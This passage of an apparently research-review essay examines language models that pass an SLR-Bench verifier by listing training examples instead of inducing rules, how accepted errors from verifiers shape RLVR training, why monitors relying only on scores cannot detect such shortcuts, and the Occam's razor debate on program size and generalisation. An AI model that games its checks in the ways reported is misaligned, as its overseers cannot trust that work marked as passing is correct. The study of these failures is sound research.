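The label is also doubtful for the three Ministral 3 models, which the paper treats as reasoning models trained without RLVR. According to its technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral trained the reasoning versions with Group Relative Policy Optimization on mathematics, code and visual reasoning after supervised training, following the recipe in *Magistral*. That recipe uses fixed rules to compare mathematical answers with a reference and runs code on up to 20 tests, and *Magistral* describes it as an RLVR framework. If Helff and colleagues tested these versions, the Ministral models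 should be classed as RLVR-trained models that gave no shortcuts.

Two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were already in that position. Olmo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that more optimisation encourages shortcuts. But the difference is small, and Olmo 3.1 also did worse on the easiest tasks, solving 81% of levels 1 to 5 compared with 99% for its predecessor.

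The same group's later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* is a larger comparison, covering 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Thirty produced no shortcuts, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.7 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. OpenAI models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS series, produced 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts (97%), though the company's later GPT-5.4 Mini produced none. Most open reasoning models now use RLVR, so the method alone can't explain why the shortcuts are so concentrated in one company's models. The training tasks, the checks or the models must also differ.

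The leaderboard also weakens the claim about reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Shortcuts became more common from low to medium effort in all four models, but from medium to high only in GPT-5 mini. One plausible explanation is that some extra reasoning helps a model come up with the list, while still more helps it find the true rule on tasks where it would otherwise have given a list. GPT-OSS 120B solved 44% of all tasks at low effort, 55% at medium and 68% at high.

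Models that fail to find a rule don't necessarily write lists instead. GPT-5 failed on half of the hardest tasks and gave only one shortcut there, even though a list would have passed on all of them. GPT-4o failed on 99% and never gave one. This partly supports the case against the verifier, because it suggests that not all language models fall back on lists when they can't find a rule. But it also means that the reward arithmetic explains why a model might write lists without predicting which models will. The group's tool page, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, claims only that "some LLMs" systematically abandon rule induction, which fits these counts better than a claim about RLVR-trained models in general.

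### Long rules that survive renaming

Renaming detects programs that depend on the names of particular objects. A program can avoid names and still be a list in all but form. If the eastbound trains are a long red train with a roof and a short red train without one, a model can write:

*A train is eastbound if it is red, long and roofed, or if it is red, short and open.*

This program lists a description of each eastbound train without naming any, so it passes with both sets of names. The same list appeared in the earlier table of eight possible trains, where it disagreed with the red-car rule on two of the three descriptions that the examples left out.

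Each of the eight labellings that fit that table's five examples can be written in terms of colour, length and roof, so renaming eliminates none of them. The test removes the easiest way of passing without a general rule, but it does not narrow the choice among programs that refer only to attributes.

A model could use the same method on harder tasks. A task with 32 trains has 16 eastbound ones, and the model could write one clause for each, describing a combination of cars that no westbound train has. A shorter program could use a single attribute that happens to separate the two groups. The renaming test would count both programs as solved, so the "solved" figures for SLR-Bench are upper limits on how often the models found the intended rule or an equivalent. The near-zero gap in the second Olmo run shows that the model didn't learn to list names, but its rules may still have been longer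 than the ground-truth rules or may fail on new trains.

Programs also grow when the extra parts bring no reward, as in the "bloat" of genetic programming, so acceptance by the verifier can't explain every oversized program.

### When accepted errors spread through training

The Olmo experiment is one case of training with a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Earlier studies modelled verifier errors as occasional, random wrong scores, and mostly found that these slow training but have little effect on the final result. Accepting a list is a different kind of error, because the verifier does it every time.

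Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums with several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors only delayed training. So did rejecting correct answers that used a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, the models soon learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed. Almost every answer then scored 1, so the models had little left to learn from. Accuracy stayed below the level reached with a perfect verifier.

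In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the beginning, then did the sum mostly correctly, but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on whether the behaviour that triggered the verifier's error replaced the behaviour needed for a correct answer. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict it.

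In the Olmo run, the renaming score levelled off but did not fall, at least within 500 steps. One might have expected a collapse like the "python" one, since writing a list replaces the search for a rule.

Moya and colleagues produced a collapse in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this outcome easy to reach by first training the model on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were correct and another 30% were copied hints. The experiment shows how far reward and correctness can diverge once a shortcut is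 common, but not how often models find one by themselves.

Test suites that people actually use give better evidence on this question. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per exercise, and some programs that pass the original tests fail the extended ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 exercises for 400 steps. Rewards came from the original tests in one group of five runs and from the extended tests in another. Zhang had registered the main analysis in advance, including the largest difference that would count as negligible, 1.5 percentage points.

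The difference on held-out exercises was 0.20 points in favour of the extended tests, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not clearly grow, starting at 14.5% and ending at 15.2%. Some of the extended tests were faulty, so not all of these programs were really wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs and found that about 48% were wrong. The original tests therefore rewarded bad programs throughout training, but this did the model no measurable harm.

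According to Zhang, training selected errors the model already made and taught it no new ones. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output on the same exercises. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, the 55 wrong programs were all different, so the model had not converged on a single trick. Two other small models gave similar results. Longer runs of 800 steps on those models showed no growth either, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

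A difference in the verifiers' errors could explain why these results look inconsistent with the Olmo experiment. A wrong Python program that passes three weak tests on one exercise doesn't help a model with the next, whereas a model that has learned to list the eastbound trains can pass every SLR-Bench task. Egashira and colleagues similarly report that, in their arithmetic task, a consistent error that the models could hardly exploit only delayed training. A verifier's mistakes seem to do the most damage when one easily learned behaviour triggers them across many tasks. This is an inference from studies with different models and tasks, and nobody has yet tested it by varying only that property.

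A verifier can accept a program that doesn't do the job even if it checks every possible input, because the specification it checks against may be incomplete. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Training raised the rate at which programs passed from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited specifications that left out some of what the task required. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its programs after reading the verifier's messages. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

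### What the scores cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that watching the training closely can't, in general, detect lists that are a product of the verifier. Two situations can have the same prompts, model and verifier but differ in whether all the accepted answers are correct. Because the verifier gives the same scores in both, the model learns the same things, and the complete record of answers, scores and updates has the same distribution. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both.

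Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't solve the problem either, because the record is consistent with many possible sets of wrong answers. For any correction based on the record alone, there is at least one such set for which the correction either fails to reduce the errors or makes correct answers less likely.

The proofs assume that nothing is known about correctness beyond the verifier's scores, but in practice people know more. Someone who reads `eastbound(train0)` recognises it as a list because they know that a train's name has nothing to do with its direction. The renaming test builds the same knowledge into the check. An audit adds a person's judgements of a sample of accepted answers. A preference for short programs also goes beyond the scores, but it rests on an assumption about which programs are likely to be right, and an extensional check can neither confirm nor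 refute that assumption.

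## The case that program size is a poor guide to truth

Since at least the early 1990s, critics have disputed the assumption that short programs are more likely to be right. They accept the theorems about short programs but deny that these give any reason to expect the shorter of two programs to do better on new cases.

### Two razors

Hocquette and Cropper credit the computer scientist Pedro Domingos with separating two versions of Occam's razor in 1999. In the first, if two programs make equally many errors on new cases, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is a goal in itself. In the second, if two programs make equally many errors on the training examples, the simpler one is preferable because it will probably make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos accepted the first version and rejected the second.

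In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Webb (1996) gives the name "Occam thesis" to the prediction that if two programs give the same answer on every training example, the simpler one will more often than not be more accurate on other examples. Because the thesis allows exceptions, testing it requires experiments on many tasks.

Webb also gives a reason to doubt in advance that a program's size is a guide to its accuracy. The rules "age from 20 to 40" and "age from 20 to 30, or from 30 to 40" differ in length but can't differ in accuracy, because they pick out the same people. Since accuracy depends on what a program computes and size depends on how it is written, something else must connect the two if they go together.

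### A guarantee for any small set of programs

The formula in the counting argument for short programs contains only the number of programs the learner might return, so the argument doesn't connect shortness to truth, even though it seems to. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gets the same guarantee from a set of mostly enormous programs. He numbers all possible programs in order of length and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples.

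With 100 examples there are 25 such primes. The program for m = 5 has about 7,000 bits, the one for m = 7 has over two million, and the one for m = 11 has about a trillion. A program with a 10% error rate has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of getting all 100 examples right. The chance that any of the 25 programs with that error rate does so is at most about 1 in 1,500. If one of the 25 fits all the examples, the learner can trust it as much as one from a set of 25 short programs. Shalizi adds that a random set of the same size would work too, as long as the learner fixes it beforehand.

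Schaffer (1993) makes a related point in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*. The theorem shows how confident a learner can be that success on the training examples will carry over to new ones, but it does not compare learners. If one learner considers only simple programs and another considers a wider range and finds a better fit, the theorem gives more assurance that the first learner's success will carry over, but no reason to expect its program to be more accurate.

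A defender of short programs can answer that a guarantee is useful only if some program in the set fits the examples. Shalizi's 25 very large programs would almost never fit real data, but short programs often do. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on what real problems are like, not on the theorem.

### One rule in two vocabularies

A program's length depends on the vocabulary it is written in. Schaffer's example uses five yes/no attributes, A1 to A5, and labels a case "true" if an odd number of them hold. The learner writes its rule as a decision tree, which tests one attribute at a time until it reaches a label. Changing any one attribute changes the label, so every path through the tree has to test all five, and the tree needs 31 tests in total.

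The same cases can also be described with new attributes. B1 is the same as A1, and each later attribute records whether an odd number of the original attributes up to that point hold. B3, for example, is true when an odd number of A1, A2 and A3 hold. Every case still has its own description, so no information is lost, but the rule is now "B5". Some short rules become longer, such as "A5", which becomes "exactly one of B4 and B5 holds".

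| Rule | Tests needed with A1–A5 | Tests needed with B1–B5 |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number of A1–A5 hold | 31 | 1 |
| A5 holds | 1 | 3 |

A learner that prefers small trees therefore favours different rules depending on how someone recorded the data. The same happens in ILP, where the background facts supply the vocabulary. Cropper and Dumančić describe a system that can learn the sorting method quicksort from a few examples, but only if the experimenter first provides relations for splitting and joining lists.

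The standard reply, that a translator program limits the effect of switching between universal languages (those that can express any program), is known as the invariance theorem. For languages U and V, the lengths of the shortest programs for a task x satisfy

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. Suppose c is 100 bits. If one task's shortest program is over 200 bits longer than another's in U, it is also the longer one in V. Smaller differences can be reversed by a change of language.

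Suppose a red-car rule takes 20 bits and a list takes 10 bits for each eastbound train. With 23 or more eastbound trains, the list is over 200 bits longer, and both languages must rank the rule as shorter. With ten, the gap is only 80 bits, so the theorem allows V to rank the list as shorter. The theorem therefore guarantees that a rule ranks ahead of a list when there are enough examples, but it does little to help choose between two general rules whose lengths stay fixed as examples accumulate.

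The theorem also doesn't apply to decision trees over a fixed set of attributes, because this language isn't universal. For the odd-number rule, the difference in tree size between the two vocabularies grows without limit as the number of attributes increases. With 20 attributes, the tree needs 1,048,575 tests in one vocabulary and one test in the other.

Webb summarises an older version of this objection by the philosopher Mario Bunge. Bunge argued that even if the world is fundamentally simple, that simplicity need not correspond to short expressions in whatever language a researcher happens to use.

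### Experiments with decision trees

Schaffer tested whether a preference for small trees improves accuracy. One strategy grew a large tree and kept it. The other also made smaller versions by pruning the branches that contributed least, then used cross-validation to choose among the large tree and the pruned ones. Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside a tenth of the training cases to test trees grown from the rest. Each trial used 50 training cases with five yes/no attributes, and Schaffer flipped some of the labels at random to simulate errors. Each experiment had 25 trials, and the table covers only those in which the two strategies' trees differed in accuracy.

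| True rule | Labels flipped | Trials that differed | Won by full tree | Accuracy, full tree | Accuracy, pruning strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 18 | 0 | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| A1, or both A2 and A3 | 10% | 17 | 1 | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| Odd number of attributes | 10% | 5 | 5 | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Odd number of attributes | 30% | 17 | 16 | 55.4% | 51.4% |
| Chosen at random | 20% | 12 | 11 | 68.6% | 61.6% |
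| Chosen at random | 30% | 16 | 13 | 58.2% | 54.9% |

Pruning helped when the true rule was small and hurt when it was large. Wrong labels, a common reason for pruning, didn't change this, but errors in the attributes sometimes did. When Schaffer also flipped each attribute value with a probability of 20%, pruning did better in 14 of 20 trials, even with random rules. In the experiments where the full tree did better, its advantage over all 25 trials was only 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points.

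Schaffer also ran the A1 experiment with a random recoding of the 32 possible cases in each trial. The true rule was the same, but in most codings it no longer corresponded to a small tree. The strategies differed in seven trials, and the full tree did better in all of them. Wolpert (1993) later proved Schaffer's main contentions formally in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, but warned that some of the experiments need careful interpretation.

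These results don't refute the Occam thesis, because pruned trees often fit the training cases less well. A defender could blame the loss of accuracy on the worse fit and still hold that smaller size helps. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, avoided this problem by comparing only trees that fitted every training case. They used a massively parallel computer to build all such trees, except those with tests that didn't separate any cases. The ground truth was "X, Y and Z all hold, or A and B both hold", which a decision tree needs at least eight tests to represent. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible cases and tested on the other 12.

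| Tests in tree | Consistent trees, average | Correct on all 32 cases, average | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 117 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 377 | 18 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,800 | 50 | 2.8% |
| 13 | 5,069 | 67 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1,911 | 15 | 0.8% |

In Murphy and Pazzani's experiments, the smallest decision trees were not the most accurate. On average, trees with five tests made fewer errors on the held-out cases than trees with four, and trees with seven made fewer than trees with six. Error then rose steadily with size from seven to 16 tests. The pattern remained when Murphy and Pazzani discarded unrepresentative training sets.

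A further 1,000 trials help explain this. In 999 of them, some tree with fewer than eight tests fitted all 20 training cases, so the smallest consistent tree was too small to be right everywhere. The best size depended on how small that tree was. When it had six tests, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate another 21%. When it had five, no larger size was a better choice. Overall, a larger size was the better choice in 599 of the 1,000 trials.

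But the same trials contain evidence for small trees. Of two consistent trees picked at random, the smaller was more likely to be the more accurate, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. On two simpler rules, "A" and "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend preferring simpler hypotheses when nothing is known about the rule. Their results are evidence against always taking the smallest program, but much weaker evidence against generally preferring smaller ones.

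Webb moved to real data and deliberately made trees larger. His program started with trees from C4.5, a widely used learner that stops dividing the cases once its tree accounts for the training set. This leaves regions with no training cases, which get the label of the nearest branch. Suppose the tree labels every case with attribute A up to 5 as positive, based on three positive cases that all have low values of attribute B. Elsewhere in the data, all five cases with B above 5 are negative. A new case with low A and high B resembles both groups.

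Webb scored the support for a label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of similar cases and P is the number with that label. Three out of three gives 0.80 and five out of five gives 0.86, so the program adds a branch that labels the empty region negative. The new tree is larger but classifies every training case the same way as the old one.

Webb tried this on 13 data sets, most of them medical, with 100 random divisions of each into 80% training and 20% test cases. The number of nodes in a tree, counting both tests and labels, typically rose by about half. He compared the accuracy of the larger trees with that of the originals on each data set, for both pruned and unpruned trees, making 26 comparisons. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in two. Both losses were on the same thyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%.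 The biggest gain was 1.6 percentage points, on a set of heart disease records.

Webb's experiment is the most direct evidence against the Occam thesis, because the original and enlarged trees performed identically on the training cases by construction. As Webb points out, it doesn't show that larger trees are better in themselves, since the program added a branch only where similar cases supported it. On eight of the 13 data sets, the best results came from pruning a tree and then enlarging it. He thinks size has seemed useful because it usually accompanies other properties that matter, such as how general a rule is.

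Other experiments favoured small trees. Hocquette and Cropper cite a study of decision trees by Saher Esmeir and Shaul Markovitch (2007) that supported the prediction Domingos rejected. Webb himself mentions a comparison by Robert Holte in which very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on many data sets but were never more accurate.

### The number of candidates tried

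Domingos proposed that the apparent effect of program size is due to the number of candidates the learner chooses among. A program that classifies 80% of trains correctly has a 1.2% chance of fitting 20 random ones. If a learner tries 100 such programs, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fits is 69%. With 1,000 programs, it is nearly certain. The programs' length doesn't affect these probabilities, so a long program that fits on the learner's first guess deserves more trust than a short one found after a thousand failures.

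In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos developed a method that estimates a program's error from the search steps that led to it. Two versions of the method significantly improved the accuracy of a rule learner. Although a program has only one true error rate, its estimate depends on how the learner found it, because a fit found after many attempts is weaker evidence about that rate.

Zahálka and Zelezný (2011), in *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, tested the proposal on 30 data sets with classifiers based on polynomials. The results supported it at the 5% significance level. They also found it hard to separate the complexity of the formulas from the number available, since a learner that may use more complex formulas usually has more of them to try.

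A richer vocabulary can make a learner less reliable even if its programs get no longer. For example, a rule might have two conditions, each requiring either the presence or the absence of a different attribute. Ten attributes allow 180 such rules, and 1,000 attributes allow about two million. The rules are all the same size, but the larger set is far more likely to contain one that fits the examples by chance.

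This argument also explains why searching for short programs often works. A learner such as Popper tests programs in order of size, so it has usually considered few alternatives by the time it finds a short one that fits. Size is therefore a fair measure of how much the learner has searched, but only if it tests candidates in that order.

### A language model's sense of plausible programs

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) replaces a search by program length with a language model that generates candidates based on what it has learned about plausible code. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the available examples. The method is meant to avoid trying every short program, since even ten characters from an alphabet of 128 can form about 10²¹ strings.

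The method uses 200 labelled examples. The researchers give the model 100 of them, and it proposes up to five Python programs. They run these on the other 100 examples, give the model no feedback on the results, and keep the program with the fewest errors, regardless of length.

The number-of-candidates argument gives this procedure a strong guarantee. The model writes its programs without seeing the second hundred examples, so the learner is choosing from only five candidates. By the same bound that defenders of short programs use, a program of any length that gets all 100 right has, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most ln(5 × 20)/100, or 4.6%.

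Singhal and colleagues tried the method on 13 yes/no tasks with inputs of length 100. The tasks included deciding whether a string is a palindrome, whether a number is prime, and whether ten unknown positions contain an odd number of 1s. When allowed to run code, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking produced programs with 100% accuracy on 10,000 new cases for ten of the tasks. Small language models trained on the same 200 examples stayed close to 50% on most tasks. On the task with ten unknown positions, even a model trained on 100,000 examples scored 50.7% on new ones, though it classified all its training examples correctly.

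Another test used out-of-distribution cases, with examples all of length 10 and new cases of lengths up to 100. As the length grew, the directly trained models' accuracy fell to about chance, while the proposed programs remained highly accurate. On two kinds of task, the proposed programs work for any length.

Two of the harder tasks suggest that familiarity matters as well as length. In one, the label depends on whether a number is prime after 47 is added to it. The program needs one more addition than an ordinary primality test, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. In the other, the label comes from the output of SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. A few lines of Python can compute it, because the language's library includes SHA-256, but accuracy was 50.1%. A model can fail to find even a short program if it is unlikely to generate that program and the examples don't point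 to it.

Plausibility doesn't fully explain the results, though. Without the ability to run code, GPT-5-Thinking reached 100% on only one of the 13 tasks. A published record of its reasoning about prime numbers shows it rejecting simple tests of the digits, moving on to remainders after division, and finally trying a standard primality test, which looks like a search that begins with simple ideas. Nearly all the hidden rules were also short programs, so the study can't show how well the method would work when the true program is long.

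### Whether real problems favour short programs

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that neural networks are already biased toward simple outputs. They defined small languages for writing number sequences, in which they could measure a sequence's complexity directly. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained models with random settings also had the bias, so it can't come entirely from training on human code. If this carries over to writing programs, a model's ratings of plausibility partly reflect a bias toward simplicity. But the experiment tested only number sequences, and the lists that GPT-5 nano wrote for the trains show that such a bias doesn't always prevent enumeration.

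Goldblum and colleagues were responding to the "no free lunch" theorems, the most general argument against any fixed preference. Schaffer gives a simple version. Suppose every possible rule is equally likely, as if someone had flipped a coin to label each possible case. As with the eight train descriptions, the labels a learner has seen then give no information about the rest, so on average every learner is right about half the unseen cases, whatever it prefers. For the cases it has seen, it does best by memorising the most common label for each, and pruning can only lower its expected accuracy.

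The reply is that real problems do not resemble coin flips, which can hardly ever be compressed. A random sequence has at most a 2⁻¹⁹ chance, or about 1 in 500,000, of being printable by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence. Goldblum and colleagues tested real data by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in ordinary tables and image collections. The labels need a shorter code when the network gives the correct ones high probability, and the researchers included the length of the network in the total. Most of the label sets still became much shorter, so they were almost certainly not drawn at random.

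Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data on topics such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks generalised well enough to suggest that very different kinds of data share some structure. The researchers conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

Schaffer and Webb accept that real problems are special. Webb attributes this to people, who choose attributes they expect to be relevant and use a learner only where they think its language can express the answer. For example, the red-car rule is short partly because someone chose to record whether each train has a red car.

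The remaining disagreement is about how far compressibility supports a preference for short programs in practice. Data is compressible if some program in a universal language describes it in fewer bits than a plain list of labels. A learner with 20 trains and a fixed set of Prolog relations needs something more specific. The true rule must be short when written in those relations, and no shorter rule can fit the examples by accident. In Murphy and Pazzani's trials, the true rule was far from random and needed only eight tests, but a smaller, incorrect tree almost always fit the 20 examples.

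## Whether longer programs fail more often on new cases

Two studies from 2026 tested programs of different sizes on new cases, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, language models wrote logical formulas much longer than the hidden ones, and these longer formulas usually failed on new cases. In the other, an ILP system searched for the smallest program that fit the examples, and that program was often no more accurate than a longer one and sometimes less accurate.

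### Formulas for small worlds

The first study is Batzoglou's benchmark INDUCTION. Each problem contains several worlds of 5 to 12 objects. An object may have property P, Q, both or neither, and arrows of two kinds, R and S, connect some of the objects. In each world, some objects are labeled positive and the rest negative. A model has to write a single formula that labels every object correctly in all the worlds.

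A hidden formula, which Batzoglou calls "planted", produced the labels. One of the planted formulas is:

∀y (S(x,y) → ∃z (S(y,z) ∧ Q(z)))

In words, an object x is positive if every S-arrow from x leads to an object that has an S-arrow to something with property Q. The formula has 15 nodes in the benchmark's notation.

The formula language has no names for individual objects, so a model can't list the positive objects the way GPT-5 nano listed the eastbound trains. An oversized formula in this benchmark therefore has to be a long description.

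The main task has 375 problems in which the model receives every fact. The 25 simplest have four worlds each, and the 150 hardest have ten. The planted formulas come from a library of about 200 templates. The generator adds a world to a problem only if that world rules out at least one surviving rival from a pool of about 1,500 formulas. It also discards problems that a very simple formula would solve. Every model received the same prompt, with a request for simple formulas and a warning against splitting the answer into cases.

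To test generalisation, Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each problem and labelled them with the planted formula. A formula succeeds on a new world only if it labels every object in that world correctly.

The table covers six of the 14 models. A "bloated" formula exceeds the planted formula by more than 25 nodes. The next two columns show how often formulas that fitted all the given worlds were right on a new world. The last column is an estimate, calculated from Batzoglou's figures, of the share of all problems on which the model's formula fitted the given worlds and would also be right on a new world.

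| Model | Fits given worlds | Bloated | New worlds, at most 1 node above planted | New worlds, more than 1 node above | Fits given and new worlds (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 4.0% | 97.6% | 41.1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 24.3% | 88.7% | 15.9% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 11.5% | 92.6% | 24.8% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 0.5% | 93.6% | 56.9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 2.7% | 96.6% | 30.4% | 23% |
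| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 4.8% | 86.8% | 20.6% | 15% |

The bloat rates are shares of all 375 problems, including those a model failed. The rates are higher as shares of correct answers only. More than half of GPT-5.2's correct formulas were bloated, compared with about a quarter of GPT-5.4's and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 129 correct formulas.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do equally well when their formulas are checked only on the given worlds, but GPT-5.4 does nearly twice as well on new worlds. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores nine points below both on the given worlds. On new ones, it scores about three points above GPT-5.4 and 15 above GPT-5.2, because it rarely wrote long formulas.

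For every model Batzoglou compared, formulas close to the planted size did better on new worlds than longer formulas. The size of the gap is uncertain for some models. The figures for long formulas range from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 73.3% for Gemini 3.1, but these two models wrote only about six and three such formulas. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are more reliable because those models wrote about 70 and 120.

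### Where a 70-node formula fails

GPT-5.4 solved the problem with the 15-node formula above by returning exactly that formula. GPT-5.2 returned one with 70 nodes that also fitted every given world. It has four conditions, and x is positive if all of them hold:

1. x has no S-arrow to itself.
2. Every S-arrow from x leads to an object that has an S-arrow of its own.
3. Some object has an S-arrow to x, or every R-arrow from x leads to an object with an S-arrow of its own.
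4. x has no S-arrows, or it has R-arrows to two different objects, or it has property Q and no S-arrow leads to it.

The second condition is the planted rule without the part about Q. It accepts every positive object but can also accept negative ones. The other three conditions correspond to nothing in the planted rule, but they happen to exclude those negative objects in the given worlds.

A three-object world is enough to show the problem. Suppose S-arrows lead from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, and R-arrows lead from a to b and to c. All four conditions hold for a, so GPT-5.2's long formula makes it positive. Under the planted rule, a is positive only if c has property Q. Removing Q from c changes the right answer but not the formula's, because the formula does not test whether any object other than x has Q.

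The formula can also classify a positive object as negative. If an object has Q and its only S-arrow leads to itself, it is positive under the planted rule but fails the first condition.

Other bloated formulas are much longer. For two planted formulas of 15 and 16 nodes, GPT-5.2 returned correct formulas of 370 and 539 nodes. The 539-node formula first tests whether the world contains an object with an R-arrow to itself and no S-arrows. It also tests whether exactly one object has property Q. Each test gives the same result for every object in a world, so it can't separate positive objects from negative ones within that world. The formula instead uses these tests to tell the given worlds apart, then applies a different condition to x in each case.

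This is close to an enumeration, except that it lists worlds instead of objects. It contains no names, so the renaming test that detects lists of trains would not detect it. In a new world, its tests still return a result, but they lead to a condition that was fitted to a different world.

### Short and long answers to the same problem

Bloated formulas might do badly only because models write them on harder problems. Batzoglou checked this by comparing different models' correct answers to the same problem, leaving out answers identical to the planted formula. On problems with both a compact and a bloated answer, the compact ones were right on 86.9% of new worlds and the bloated ones on 12.5%. The compact answer did better on 92% of these problems and worse on 3%.

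The gap between the shortest and longest correct answers, whether or not either was bloated, was smaller, at 36.4 percentage points. The longest answer did better on 6% of problems. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and between problems, success fell by 0.63 percentage points per extra node, or about 16 points for 25 nodes. This is an average slope and can't hold at every length, because 355 extra nodes would put the success rate far below zero.

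Hard problems therefore don't explain the result, but the control doesn't show what the successful formulas have in common besides being short. A formula that is logically equivalent to the planted one is right on every possible world, whatever its length. Many answers near the planted size are probably equivalent in this way, and excluding the identical ones leaves the rest in. If so, the 86.9% largely measures how often a compact answer was equivalent to the planted formula.

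Formulas shorter than the planted one offer a better test, because they are less likely to be rewordings of it. On one problem, the planted 20-node formula makes an object positive if it has neither P nor Q and has an R-arrow to an object with P but not Q. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 both replaced the second condition with "has an S-arrow", giving a 13-node formula. This formula fitted all the given worlds, although S does not appear in the planted one.

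Batzoglou's results on new worlds group formulas shorter than the planted one with those of the same size, but another table in the paper gives the number of shorter ones. About 7% of Grok 4's answers in this group were shorter than the planted formula, and the group succeeded on 97.6% of new worlds. For Gemini 3, about a third were shorter, and the group succeeded on 77.3%. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 fall between these two models on both measures. This suggests that answers shorter than the planted formula fail much more often than answers of the same size, although the comparison is between whole models and other differences between them could contribute.

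### When short formulas fail too

On a second task in the benchmark, a short formula that fits the examples can be almost as unreliable as a long one. Each of the task's 200 problems has seven or eight ordinary worlds and two or three contrast worlds. The proposed formula must label every object correctly in the ordinary worlds. In each contrast world, the labels come from a plausible but wrong formula, and the proposed formula must label at least one object differently.

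Models did well on this task. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of the problems and GPT-5.4 79.0%, nearly twice their rates on the main task. But few of their formulas held up on new ordinary worlds:

| Model | At most 1 node above planted | More than 1 node above |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4 | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.2% | 2.3% |

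Longer formulas did worse on new worlds, but even the best group of short ones failed on more than 80% of them. When Batzoglou compared answers to the same problem, compact formulas succeeded on 6.4% of new worlds and bloated ones on 1.7%. Of the 102 problems with both kinds of answer, the compact one did better on 14% and worse on 5%. The two tied on the rest, in most cases presumably because both failed.

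The difference from the main task is probably due to how the generator chooses worlds. In the main task, each new world has to rule out a rival formula. In the contrastive task, the generator leaves two to four rivals that fit all the ordinary worlds, for the contrast worlds to rule out. Some of these rivals have ten nodes or fewer, so a short wrong formula can pass on the ordinary worlds.

On one problem with an 18-node planted formula, GPT-5.2 produced "x has an R-arrow or property Q" and Grok 4 produced "x has an R-arrow or property P". Both eight-node formulas passed, though they give different results for any object that has no R-arrow and only one of the two properties.

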